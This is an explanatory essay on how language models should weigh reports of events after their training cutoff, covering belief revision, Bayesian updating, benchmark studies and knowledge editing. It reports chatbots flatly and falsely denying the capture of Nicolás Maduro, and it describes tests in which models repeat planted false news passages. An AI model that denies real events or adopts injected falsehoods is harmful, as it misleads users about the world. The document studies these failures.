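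A more basic gap for the present problem is that neither theory accounts for the passing of time. In both, beliefs change only in response to new information, so if a person learns nothing, update leaves their beliefs as they were, however long they wait. A model that followed the postulates would therefore still believe that A is prime minister after 17 months, or after 40 years, unless somebody told it otherwise.

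This is partly because belief sets have no degrees. A sentence is in $K$ or it isn't, and that leaves out information that should affect later changes. Suppose a model believes that A is prime minister and, a little more firmly, that F is finance minister. It then learns that one of the two has left, so it gives up A. If it had just read a new article confirming that A was still in office, it should have given up F instead. But it already believed what the article said, so reading it would not have changed its belief set. In the original AGM theory, the result of a revision depends only on the belief set and the new information, so the model would have to give up A in both cases. Friedman and Halpern make this point with an abstract version of the example, and much later work on repeated revision tracks how firmly people hold their beliefs.

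Levi raised a different objection, that AGM describes what people suppose for the sake of argument rather than what they learn. Bonanno gives the example of a colleague, Louis, who he believes is afraid of social gatherings. If he supposes that Louis went to last night's party, he concludes that Louis was anxious and left early. If he learns that Louis went, he may begin to doubt that Louis has this fear. A model that treats a news report as a hypothetical scenario can work out what would follow from it without changing any of its beliefs. Gemini seemed to treat current search results this way when its reasoning called them an alternate reality.

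Researchers also disagree about the update postulates. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, checked ten update methods from the literature and found that most of them violated most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. For revision, Almeida and Casals note that the exact AGM method is computationally intractable in the worst case, and that the theory gives little guidance on where to get the ranking it needs. We shouldn't expect a language model to carry out these operations sentence by sentence, but they are useful here for clarifying which beliefs a piece of news does and doesn't call into question.

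### The two-step Bayesian rule

Friedman and Halpern show that revision and update can both work by conditioning, which means ruling out whatever conflicts with what one has learned and keeping the relative ranking of everything else. In their framework, a person ranks possible histories of the world by plausibility. At each moment, they carry the ranking forward to the next point in time, then discard the histories that conflict with what they now know. With probabilities in place of rankings, this becomes a standard method for tracking something that changes and can be observed only indirectly.

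Let $X_c$ be the prime minister at the cutoff and $X_n$ the prime minister now. In the first step, the model carries its old beliefs forward through every change that could have happened since:

$$P^-(X_n = y) = \sum_x P(X_n = y \mid X_c = x)\,P(X_c = x)$$

The minus sign marks a probability from before any news arrives. This extends the earlier calculation of A's chances to everyone who might hold the office. A's probability is about 69 per cent (0.99 × 0.70), and the rest is divided among possible successors, including B. Confidence that A is still in office now falls over time, even without news.

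In the second step the model weighs the evidence $e$, such as a user's report:

$$P(X_n = y \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid X_n = y)\,P^-(X_n = y)}{\sum_z P(e \mid X_n = z)\,P^-(X_n = z)}$$

This replaces the Success postulate. Evidence that is much more likely to appear if B is in office greatly raises the probability that B is, while a claim that people often invent raises it only a little. A report that confirms an existing belief makes that belief harder to overturn later.

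The same calculation can correct the past, provided that the model keeps the past in view and considers $X_c$ and $X_n$ together:

$$P(X_c = x, X_n = y \mid e) \propto P(e \mid X_n = y)\,P(X_n = y \mid X_c = x)\,P(X_c = x)$$

The choice between revision and update then becomes a matter of probability. Suppose that the model has learned beyond doubt that B is prime minister. Before this it was 99 per cent sure that A held the office at the cutoff, and it gave B a 0.5 per cent chance of having been the holder already. Suppose also that B had one chance in ten of being the successor if A left. For a gap of 17 months, the two main explanations have these weights:

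$$\text{A left and B followed: } 0.99 \times 0.30 \times 0.1 \approx 0.030$$

$$\text{B was already in office: } 0.005 \times 0.70 \approx 0.0035$$

The first is more than eight times as likely as the second. The next table repeats the calculation for a shorter gap, and for a report that a country's capital is a different city from the one the model remembers. It uses the same illustrative rates of change, 0.25 a year for the prime minister and 0.002 a year for the capital.

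| Fact in the news | Gap | The world changed | The model's memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 17 months | 89% | 11% |
| Prime minister | 2 months | 46% | 54% |
| Capital city | 17 months | 5% | 95% |

The model should therefore say "A was, and B now is" about the prime minister after 17 months, and "I was probably wrong" about the capital. After two months it can't tell which explanation is right, so it should say that its information about A was either mistaken or went out of date very recently. These figures depend heavily on how reliable the model's memory is. If it were 99.9 per cent sure of A and gave a 0.05 per cent chance that B already held the office, a change would be about eight times as likely as a mistake even after two months.

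The method needs a probability for every possible change. In principle this could mean assigning a probability to every possible history, and Friedman and Halpern note that even a world with two states has uncountably many histories. The usual simplification is the Markov assumption, that the chance of the next change depends only on the present state and not on how the world got there. This makes the calculation manageable but fits some facts badly. A prime minister who has just survived a party revolt may be less secure than one who has not, even though the same person is in office. A model can allow for this by including the revolt in its description of the present state, if it knows the revolt took place.

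## How a model should treat reports of later events

The two-step rule lets a model weigh news against what it already believed, but the model also has to interpret gaps in its knowledge correctly. A model whose training text ends in June 2025 would have no record of B's appointment in March 2026 whether or not it took place, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence against the appointment.

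### When not having heard is evidence

People often conclude that something hasn't happened because they would have heard about it if it had. The philosopher Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, gives the example of a fan who worries that a team will trade its star player. As long as no news of a trade appears, the fan can reasonably think the player hasn't moved. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly in two decades. It had fallen, but with relatively little news coverage.

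*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on Goldberg's account of when this reasoning works. Roughly, it works when a person has a source that reliably covers the subject, enough time has passed for news to come out, the source has reported nothing, and the person would be likely to notice a report. For a language model, the source is its training text. A model with a June 2025 cutoff meets these conditions fairly well for a change of prime minister in 2023. A change in May 2025 may have too little coverage before the text ends, and a change in March 2026 has none.

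The strength of the evidence is a ratio. With $E$ for the event,

$$\frac{P(\text{no memory} \mid E)}{P(\text{no memory} \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

Suppose a model remembers 95 per cent of changes of prime minister from well before its cutoff. If it has no memory of a reported change from that period, the odds that the change happened fall to about a twentieth of what they were. The model would have no memory of an event after the cutoff whether or not it happened, so the lack of memory does not affect the odds.

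A model's lack of memory can be very slight evidence against a report of a later event, because some events leave signs before they happen. Most prime ministers are well known before they take office, so a model that remembers no politician called B has some reason to doubt that B was prime minister nine months after the cutoff.

Hundleby points out in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2021) that relying on coverage in this way keeps discussion to a minimum and helps justify dismissing surprising claims. This saves time when the coverage exists, but a model that wrongly assumes its training text covers the present will dismiss true news just as quickly.

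### Weighing a report against the gap

In the running example, A has a 0.30 chance of having left office during the 17 months since the cutoff. If B is one of ten equally likely successors, the chance that B is prime minister is 0.03 before anyone says anything. A user then reports B's appointment. If such a report is 100 times likelier when it is true than when it is false, the odds become

$$\frac{0.03}{0.97} \times 100 \approx 3.1,$$

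which is a probability of about 0.76. A's chance falls from 0.70 to about 0.18, and the other nine candidates share the rest.

A model that doesn't account for the gap might put the chance of any change at 0.01. B then starts at 0.001, and the same report raises it only to about 0.09. This model gives the user's report exactly as much weight as the first model does, so what may look like healthy scepticism is a mistake about how much time has passed.

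The figure of 100 depends on how often people make such reports falsely. If one user in 50 mentions B's appointment when B is in office, and one in 5,000 claims it when B isn't, the ratio is 100. Someone inventing a story could name any of the ten candidates, or someone else, so false reports about B in particular should be rare.

The date of the reported event also matters. If the user had said that B took office well before the cutoff, the model's lack of any memory of it would count against the claim. With the same starting probability and the factor of 0.05 from above, the probability that the claim is true would be only about 13 per cent. A model that can't tell when an event is supposed to have happened should ask the user, because the answer determines whether its memory is relevant.

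### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the strike (Fortune, 2026). Wired asked several AI assistants about the attack that day, and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center, quotes their answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was not a captive. Perplexity, a search assistant, said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It suggested that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

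In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus adds that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media. He also reports that Claude and Google's assistant did not get the news wrong.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model has no information from after its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the software searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that inconsistent decisions about when to search had caused the wrong answers.

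Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. Software decides whether to search based on the wording and context of each request, and companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computing to the answer. Factual questions call for the opposite approach, because a surprising claim needs more checking than an ordinary one. A system that saves effort on implausible questions will do worst when something implausible happens.

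The Tow Center's test does not prove that ChatGPT was inconsistent, because the correct answer on 5 January may have been the result of a repair. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing of the problem and found that OpenAI had apparently fixed it already. The Tow Center's reply to Wired still holds, though, because ChatGPT could have searched on the first day, whatever its cutoff.

The cutoff explains why ChatGPT didn't know about the raid, and the failure to search explains why it didn't find out. Neither explains the denial, because a model in that position can still say that it doesn't know. ChatGPT instead made a firm claim about an event some 15 months after its training text ended.

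Doubt was reasonable, since foreign troops rarely capture a sitting president. Suppose that the model gave such an event one chance in 10,000 before the user mentioned it. A report 100 times likelier if true would raise this only to 1 per cent. But a model with no recent information, asked about something this important, should treat that 1 per cent as a reason to search. (Gemini 3's disbelief about 2025 was harder to excuse, because the date itself should not have surprised it.)

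The Tow Center calls the failure to search "a product defect", since companies advertise search as a way to keep answers current. Users who believe the advertising will assume that an answer about this morning's news draws on this morning's reports. If the model hasn't searched, its answer can therefore mislead them about its sources as well as about the news. Outsiders can't easily check what a developer has told its model about searching. Willison notes, for example, that Anthropic's published prompts for Claude leave out the instructions for web search.

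### "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff"

Softening such a denial to "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff" is still a poor reply to a report of later news, even though it sounds careful.

On one reading, the model's statement means that the event had not happened by September 2024. That is true of the raid on Venezuela and of every other event of 2025 and 2026. The model could say the same about a real invasion or an invented one, so the statement doesn't help the user tell them apart.

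The statement can also be read as a claim about the present. "Hasn't happened" normally means "hasn't happened up to now", and a user who has just asked about today's news will probably take it that way. The phrase about the cutoff then sounds like a detail about the model's sources, attached to a denial. The same words can therefore be true but useless on one reading and false on the other.

Perplexity's reply had a similar fault. The Tow Center accepts that it was technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025, but that seems too generous. The date applied to the claim that Maduro was still president, while the statement that there had been no invasion was undated and false. Saying that credible reporting doesn't support something also implies having checked the current reporting, and by then news organisations had published plenty that did support it.

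A better reply would be, "My information ends in September 2024, so I can't tell from memory whether this has happened." This doesn't say that the event hasn't happened or suggest that the user has fallen for a hoax. The Tow Center worries that people who have read accurate news will believe a confident denial and conclude that someone has manipulated them.

### Believing false reports

A model that accepts every report in its context makes the opposite mistake. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured this with 3,629 questions about dated events. Lai and Huang first asked each model a question on its own to see whether it knew the answer, then repeated the question with each of three news-style passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. One passage supported the right answer, one a plausible false answer, and one left the question open. About half of the events happened between January 2020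 and April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and the rest between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs.

The ordinary prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. When the passage was false, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer to 42.7 per cent of the questions about earlier events and 92.0 per cent of those about later ones. Remembering the right answer seems to be the main reason it resisted false passages. On questions about earlier events, it gave the planted answer 33 per cent of the time when it had known the right answer without the passage, and 76 per cent of the time when it hadn't.

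These figures don't show that it was unreasonable for GPT-5.1 to use the passages. Their subjects were plausible, the model had no memory to check them against, and most news articles that people paste into a chat are probably real. With true passages about later events, it gave the right answer 86.9 per cent of the time, so it repeated false passages about as often as true ones. No model could have reliably told the true passages from the false ones, since they named no sources and matched in length and style.

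An honest model in this position would attribute the answer by saying, "According to the passage you gave me, it was B." Lai and Huang allowed only a bare answer or a code for abstaining, so their test can't show whether GPT-5.1 would have attributed its answers if allowed to. It also can't show how well models weigh sources. Language models wrote the passages and graded the replies without human checks, although a second model agreed with the first model's grades on 92 per cent of a balanced sample.

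Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that seems safer. It told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and to abstain if it wasn't, but also to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. The table shows the results for three of the six models. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available when the researchers tested the earlier events.)

| Model and events | Planted answer, ordinary prompt (%) | Planted answer, checking prompt (%) | Right with true passage, ordinary prompt (%) | Right with true passage, checking prompt (%) |
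|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before cutoff | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.1, after cutoff | 92.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini, before cutoff | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| o4-mini, after cutoff | 80.5 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after cutoff | 71.6 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 56.0 |

For earlier events, the checking prompt made GPT-5.1 repeat more false passages and withhold more answers that true passages supported. Of the 550 correct answers it lost with true passages, 536 became abstentions. On 186 questions it had previously answered correctly with either passage, it now repeated the false passage and declined to answer when given the true one. The prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more cautious about later events, but eliminated more correct answers than false ones.

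To separate the effects of the two instructions, Lai and Huang tested 902 of the later questions with a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check. This raised o4-mini's share of planted answers from 82.3 to 97.3 per cent, and the prompt that also asked for a check lowered it only to 95.6 per cent. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to have caused the increase, though the prompts also differed in other wording.

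Another prompt instructed the model to put its own knowledge first and warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading. On earlier events, it recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with planted ones, and it hardly affected answers from true passages. It would be dangerous as a general rule because it also told the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge was probably wrong, and a true report of B's appointment contradicts the model's old belief about A. FutureBench probably understates this danger, because many of its later questions concern new events, where a model has no old answer for a passage to contradict.

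The instruction should therefore depend on the date. A model can reasonably prefer a firm memory to an unsourced passage when both concern 2023, but it should treat its memory as only a starting point when the passage concerns a time after the cutoff.

### When someone withdraws a report

Reports can also turn out to be unreliable after a model has accepted them. If the user admits that the article about B was satire, and the model has no other evidence, it should return to its earlier estimate of 70 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B. It shouldn't conclude that A is certainly still in office, since the withdrawal is no evidence about A. If an independent news report also named B, the model should still believe that B is in office, but less confidently. If each report was 100 times more likely to appear if B was in office than if B wasn't, the probability for B would fall from 99.7 per cent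 to 76 per cent.

Models often fail at a simpler version of this. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose among three candidates. The rule was to pick whoever had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. At first one candidate had priority, and the models always chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew that priority and asked again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1 per cent of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, and was therefore still correct, the models kept their answer only 46.7 per cent of the time.

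The models may treat a withdrawal as a hint that their answer was wrong, as it often is in conversation. The pattern did not hold on a set of questions about tracking changing situations, where the models did slightly better when the answer should stay the same (64.5 per cent) than when it should change (56.4 per cent).

Writing a short reason before answering raised the 46.7 per cent to 74.5 per cent. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 percentage points on the candidate task and 3.2 on average across four tasks. Training worked much better, raising the share of answers that Qwen3-14B kept when it should have from 17.1 per cent to 99.8 per cent. But models trained on the candidate task improved by only 2 to 6 points, on average, at keeping correct answers in the other tasks. They may have learned how to handle that task rather than how to reconsider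 evidence.

These are artificial problems, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Still, a chat model would be easy to mislead if it dropped a well-supported fact because a user withdrew one of the sources for it. Someone could make the model doubt a true event by supplying a weak report of it and then withdrawing the report.

### Neither confirming nor denying

In the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. In the older wording of the November prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), Claude "avoids agreeing with or denying" claims about later events because it can't verify them when search is off.

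The rule would have prevented ChatGPT's denial about Maduro. It would also stop a model from endorsing a false story, and people could share such an endorsement as confirmation that a politician had died or an election had been annulled. A model can follow the rule without a good estimate of how likely each claim is. Many models are badly calibrated about changeable facts, and an estimate from such a model could do more harm than saying nothing. The rule doesn't require Claude to be neutral about everything. If a user reports that a mathematician proved in August 2026 that 91 is prime, Claude can check the arithmetic and disagree.

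On the other hand, the rule treats very different claims alike. A model that gives the same response to "B is prime minister" and "a footballer is now king" withholds useful information, since it has good reason to think the first is much more likely. The logicians' credibility-limited revision at least separates claims a believer will accept from those it won't, while this rule puts nearly all later news in one category. People also associate "I can neither confirm nor deny" with officials who know the answer and won't give it.

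The model could instead state a probability, replying in the running example that B is about 76 per cent likely to be prime minister. This reports its belief accurately, but the user may not realise that nearly all of the 76 per cent comes from their own report. Before the user spoke, the model gave B only a 3 per cent chance. A user who treats the new figure as independent evidence is counting their own report twice.

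The model helps the user more by sharing the evidence it had independently than by only refusing to take sides. It could say, "I can't confirm this, because my information ends in June 2025. A was in office then, but a change since then would not be surprising, and B was one of the likely successors." This follows Anthropic's rule, since it neither confirms nor denies the appointment. If the user asks for a number, the model can give one and explain that the number is based mainly on what the user said.

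The rule also leaves open what Claude should do next. If the user wants a letter to the new prime minister, Claude can address it to B because the user said B was appointed, without vouching for the appointment. Refusing to write the letter, or addressing it to A, would treat the report as false.

### Notices from the developer

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using the system prompt to tell the model about later events. Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Haiku 4.5 includes two such notices, which differ in ways that matter for honesty.

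One example is a correction about Donald Trump's presidency that Anthropic has since dropped for Opus 4.7. It states that he won the election of November 2024, took office on 20 January 2025 and is the current president, all of which falls just before the model's reliable cutoff. Its weakness is that it calls him the "current" president but is undated. If it stayed in place after Trump left office, the model would have an outdated claim in its context as well as in its weights.

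The other notice covers export controls and the suspension of two Claude models, and it also appears in the Opus 5 prompt. It dates each event and, unlike the election notice, includes a warning that more may have happened since. Willison (2026) says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm these events if someone asks, so a model can set aside its usual neutrality when a notice gives it a source it can rely on.

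Every developer notice should include dates and a warning, as in this example about the prime minister: "On 12 March 2026 B replaced A after winning an election. This notice dates from 30 November 2026." The model could then infer that A's term had ended, that the cabinet had probably changed too, and how old the news was.

Developers can't write a notice for every event, and the notices they do write may reflect their own interests. Anthropic is a party to the export controls story, for example, so it is right to send users to a linked statement and to newer information. Omitting a notice can also leave a gap. The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't include the export controls notice. That model's training text runs to June 2026, so it may cover the 12 June suspension but not Anthropic's decision to restore access on 1 July.

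A model also needs to know that a notice comes from its developer. Anthropic warns Claude that users can add text to their own messages and present it as coming from the company. A notice in the system prompt therefore deserves more trust than the same words in a user's message.

### Source, plausibility and stakes

How a model responds to a report should depend on how likely the event was beforehand and how much evidence the report adds. The table combines the two, using invented starting probabilities. One report is 100 times more likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't, and two independent reports of that quality are 10,000 times more likely. The last column is for wide coverage that is a million times more likely if the event happened.

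| Reported event | Chance before any report | After one report | After two independent reports | After wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is prime minister, allowing for the gap | 3% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| B is prime minister, ignoring the gap | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Foreign troops have captured a president | 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| A footballer is now king | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

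Strong evidence can correct even a poor first estimate, as the second row shows. Searching when uncertain is therefore more important for a model than getting its first estimate exactly right. The reports must be independent, because ten websites that copy one mistaken story provide little more evidence than one.

The size of the factor should depend on the source. A dated report from an established news outlet that explains how B took office deserves more weight than a passing remark. A claim deserves less weight when the user would benefit from the model believing it. For example, a user might say that a new law permits something the model would otherwise refuse to help with. A true report and a convenient lie would look much the same in this case, so the factor may be close to 1.

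The stakes affect how the model uses the resulting probability. Under the scoring used earlier for the prime minister, replying "probably B" at 76 per cent scores about 0.37, and a search that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.80 minus a deduction for searching. Searching is better unless that deduction exceeds about 0.43. If search isn't available, the model can use B's name in a practice speech without much qualification. For a legal document, it should ask the user to check an official source first.

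The model should also consider which mistake would be worse. If a user says that a manufacturer recalled their medicine last week, even a 9 per cent chance that the report is true justifies telling the user to call a pharmacist before the next dose. If a user says that regulators have withdrawn a warning about overdoses, a 76 per cent chance is far too low for the model to drop the warning.

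## Updating the model itself: knowledge editing and further training

A notice or news report in the context can give a model information about B, but only while it stays there. A developer who wants the model to have that information in every conversation has to change the weights. *Knowledge editing* changes them so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. The alternative is to train the model further on new text.

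After an honest update, the model should name B when asked who is prime minister or who leads the cabinet, and it should still say that A was prime minister in June 2025. It should be only as sure of B as the evidence for the appointment allows.

### How ROME edits a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". They ran this prompt normally and recorded every internal state. Then they ran it with random noise added to the landmark's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one recorded state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

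The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed its name.

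ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a memory that maps a key $k$, which represents the subject, to a value $v$, which encodes what the model recalls about it. To change the prime minister, ROME first computes the country's key $k_*$ by averaging the model's internal states for the country's name after each of 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The prime minister is" with "B". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "[country] is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a country.

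The last step changes the weights so that the key produces the new value. With $C$ for a matrix that records which keys commonly occur in Wikipedia text, the new weights are

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The added term is "rank-one" because it is the product of a single column and a single row. Its effect on any key $k$ is

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

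The fraction is 1 for the country's own key, so the result is exactly $v_*$. It should be close to 0 for an unrelated key, so the old value stays almost unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited GPT-2 XL favoured the new answer over the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, it favoured the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent, because it spread the new answer to those subjects too.

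ROME also has limits that matter when updating who is prime minister. Its edits work in one direction, so a model edited to complete "The prime minister is" with "B" may still fail to complete "B is" with "the prime minister". Edited models also generate false details that fit the new fact. After the edit about Curie, the model's output said that he had invented the first vaccine.

Later tests found that editing works less well than these scores suggest. Earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of an answer before scoring the rest, and cut off its reply at the length of the right answer, which hid any errors that followed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 2 answered freely, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. One method that almost never worked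 lowered the average, while ROME succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent.

### Does the model still know about A?

ROME has no natural way to tie an edit to a date. A model reads from left to right, so in the question "Who was prime minister of this country in June 2025?" it computes the country's key before it reaches the date. If the date comes first, it can change the key slightly, but ROME averages over random openings to reduce the effect of such differences. A question about June 2025 therefore retrieves much the same altered value as a question about today. Later layers could still use the date to choose between A and B, but the edit doesn't train them to do so.

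In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model remembers an old fact after a newer one is edited in. They distinguish correcting a model's error from updating it after the world has changed, much as logicians distinguish revision from update, and argue that an update should preserve the old fact with its dates. They collected 8,820 sequences of facts, many of them about which team an athlete played for. In each sequence, they started with a fact that the open model GPT-J could already recall and edited in the next one. They then asked the model who holds the position now, who held it in an earlier period, and who the previous holder was.

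| Method | Current holder (%) | Holder in an earlier period (%) | "Previous" holder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 30.3 | 24.3 |

MEMIT extends ROME to insert many facts at once. The damage occurred even though Yin and colleagues had added dates to the statements used for editing. In the running example, the edit would probably correct the model's outdated answer about November 2026 but make its correct answer about June 2025 wrong. That would make the model worse for a historian, or for a lawyer checking who signed a decree.

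METO, the proposed remedy, inserts the old and new facts together with their dates. It also edits the model to complete statements such as "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". This helps, but the edited models still miss at least two thirds of the questions about the past. When used with MEMIT, METO also makes the models worse at naming the current holder.

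Newer methods try to make a single edit respond to dates. *PRISM Edit* (2026) addresses the weakness in ROME by optimising one value so that the model's answer depends on the time mentioned in the prompt. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) adjusts an attention head, a component that moves information between words, while the model is answering, without changing the weights. Strengthening certain heads changed the answer for a particular year. This could help a model use dated facts it already has, but it can't supply the name of a successor missing from its training data.

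### Does it change who leads the cabinet?

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. If Lionel Messi moves to another club, for instance, the league he plays in and the country where he lives may change too.

Cohen and colleagues' tests apply easily to the prime minister example. After an edit that makes B the prime minister, the model should give B's party when asked for the prime minister's party. It should also name B when a question identifies the country only by its capital or by another name. Its answer about which city is the capital should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only related questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the methods that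 change weights averaged between 38 and 66 per cent on these tests.

Popular subjects were especially difficult. When ROME edited facts about subjects chosen at random from across Wikidata, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences right. For subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, it got 5.5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular subject, so there is more to change. A country's government is a popular subject in this sense, and an edited model could easily name B as prime minister and A as leader of the cabinet. (Edits to the current year had a similar fault, since changing the year OLMo 2 stated left its verb tenses years away.)

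Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. On recent facts from Wikidata, a small LLaMA model correctly answered 74.8 per cent of questions that combined the new fact with another fact about the new person or thing, compared with 47.8 per cent after a ROME edit. The prompted model also failed more safely. In a sample of 200 errors, it declined to answer 71 per cent of the time and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer 18 per cent. For ROME, the figures were 45 and 34.5 per cent, and in the remaining cases the model gave the old answer.

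*ScEdit* (2025) tests whether a real change carries over into step-by-step instructions, which are closer to how people use a model. Stating the change in the prompt scored 99.5 on direct questions and 84.4 in instructions. MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict the necessary weight changes, scored 98.6 and 74.2. A model could therefore name the new prime minister correctly when asked but still address a letter to the old one.

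### Is there a belief to edit?

Editing assumes that the model has a belief to replace. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They used nine methods to edit facts in Llama 3 8B, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. On one common test set, the edited models gave the new answer at least 95 per cent of the time. They also gave it between 67 and 77 per cent of the time when the prompt ended in "is not", so the edited model would output both that her mother tongue is English and that it is not.

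Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit links a name to an answer, largely regardless of what the sentence means. The evidence from negation is mixed, because on another of their four test sets the new answer followed "is not" only 4 to 8 per cent of the time, and small models are bad at negation in general. A simpler test gives stronger evidence. After MEMIT edits, the model Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time, but when asked whether the same statement was true or false, it was right only 37.3 per cent of the time. If a model names B as prime minister but then judges "B is prime minister" false, it has learned to give the new answer without believing it, at least on the behavioural account of belief.

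Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing is a form of belief revision, so it inherits problems that philosophers have not solved. An edit also leaves out information that people rely on when they change their minds. It usually consists of a prompt, "The prime minister is", and a new answer, "B", with no date, source, or indication of whether the developer is correcting a mistake or reporting an election. The model therefore has no basis for treating A as a former prime minister rather than as an error.

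Even a clear fact can leave several possibilities open. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Likewise, "A has left office" doesn't identify a successor. A model should then spread its probability across the possible answers, but the people who write editing tests usually need a single correct one.

It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. On one view, a model has no beliefs of its own and simulates the many people who wrote its training text. An edit might then change what the model writes in the style of an encyclopedia but not what it writes as a journalist in 2025, for whom "A" is the right answer. On another view, the model is a database, and the developer is responsible for keeping it consistent. Hase and colleagues reply that developers also train chat models to be truthful and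 consistent, which gives some reason to credit the models with beliefs. They don't settle how well this training works.

A model can express confidence in two ways. To convey that B is 76 per cent likely to be prime minister, it could give the word "B" a probability of 76 per cent, or it could always write "B, with about 76 per cent confidence". An edit may change one without changing the other. ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible, without matching either kind of confidence to the evidence. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the new answer ended up 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on average. A model edited because of a rumour would therefore be about as sure as one edited after an official announcement.

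### An edited model and an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues tested how far an edit falls short of rational belief change by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikidata, with simple sentences about facts such as people's education and occupations. Some facts made others more likely; for example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this corpus until it had memorised over 90 per cent of its 100,000 facts.

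Their ideal reasoner learns by counting. If there are $K$ possible schools, and $n_o$ of the $N$ sentences about a person's education name school $o$, the probability that the person studied there is

$$P(o) = \frac{1 + n_o}{K + N}.$$

An edit counts as extra sentences. With ten possible schools and 20 sentences that all name the old one, an edit worth 20 sentences gives the new school a probability of 42 per cent. An edit worth 1,000 sentences, one of the two weights Hase and colleagues used, gives it 97 per cent. The reasoner then works out the person's likely occupation by averaging over the schools:

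$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{o} P(\text{job} \mid o)\,P(o)$$

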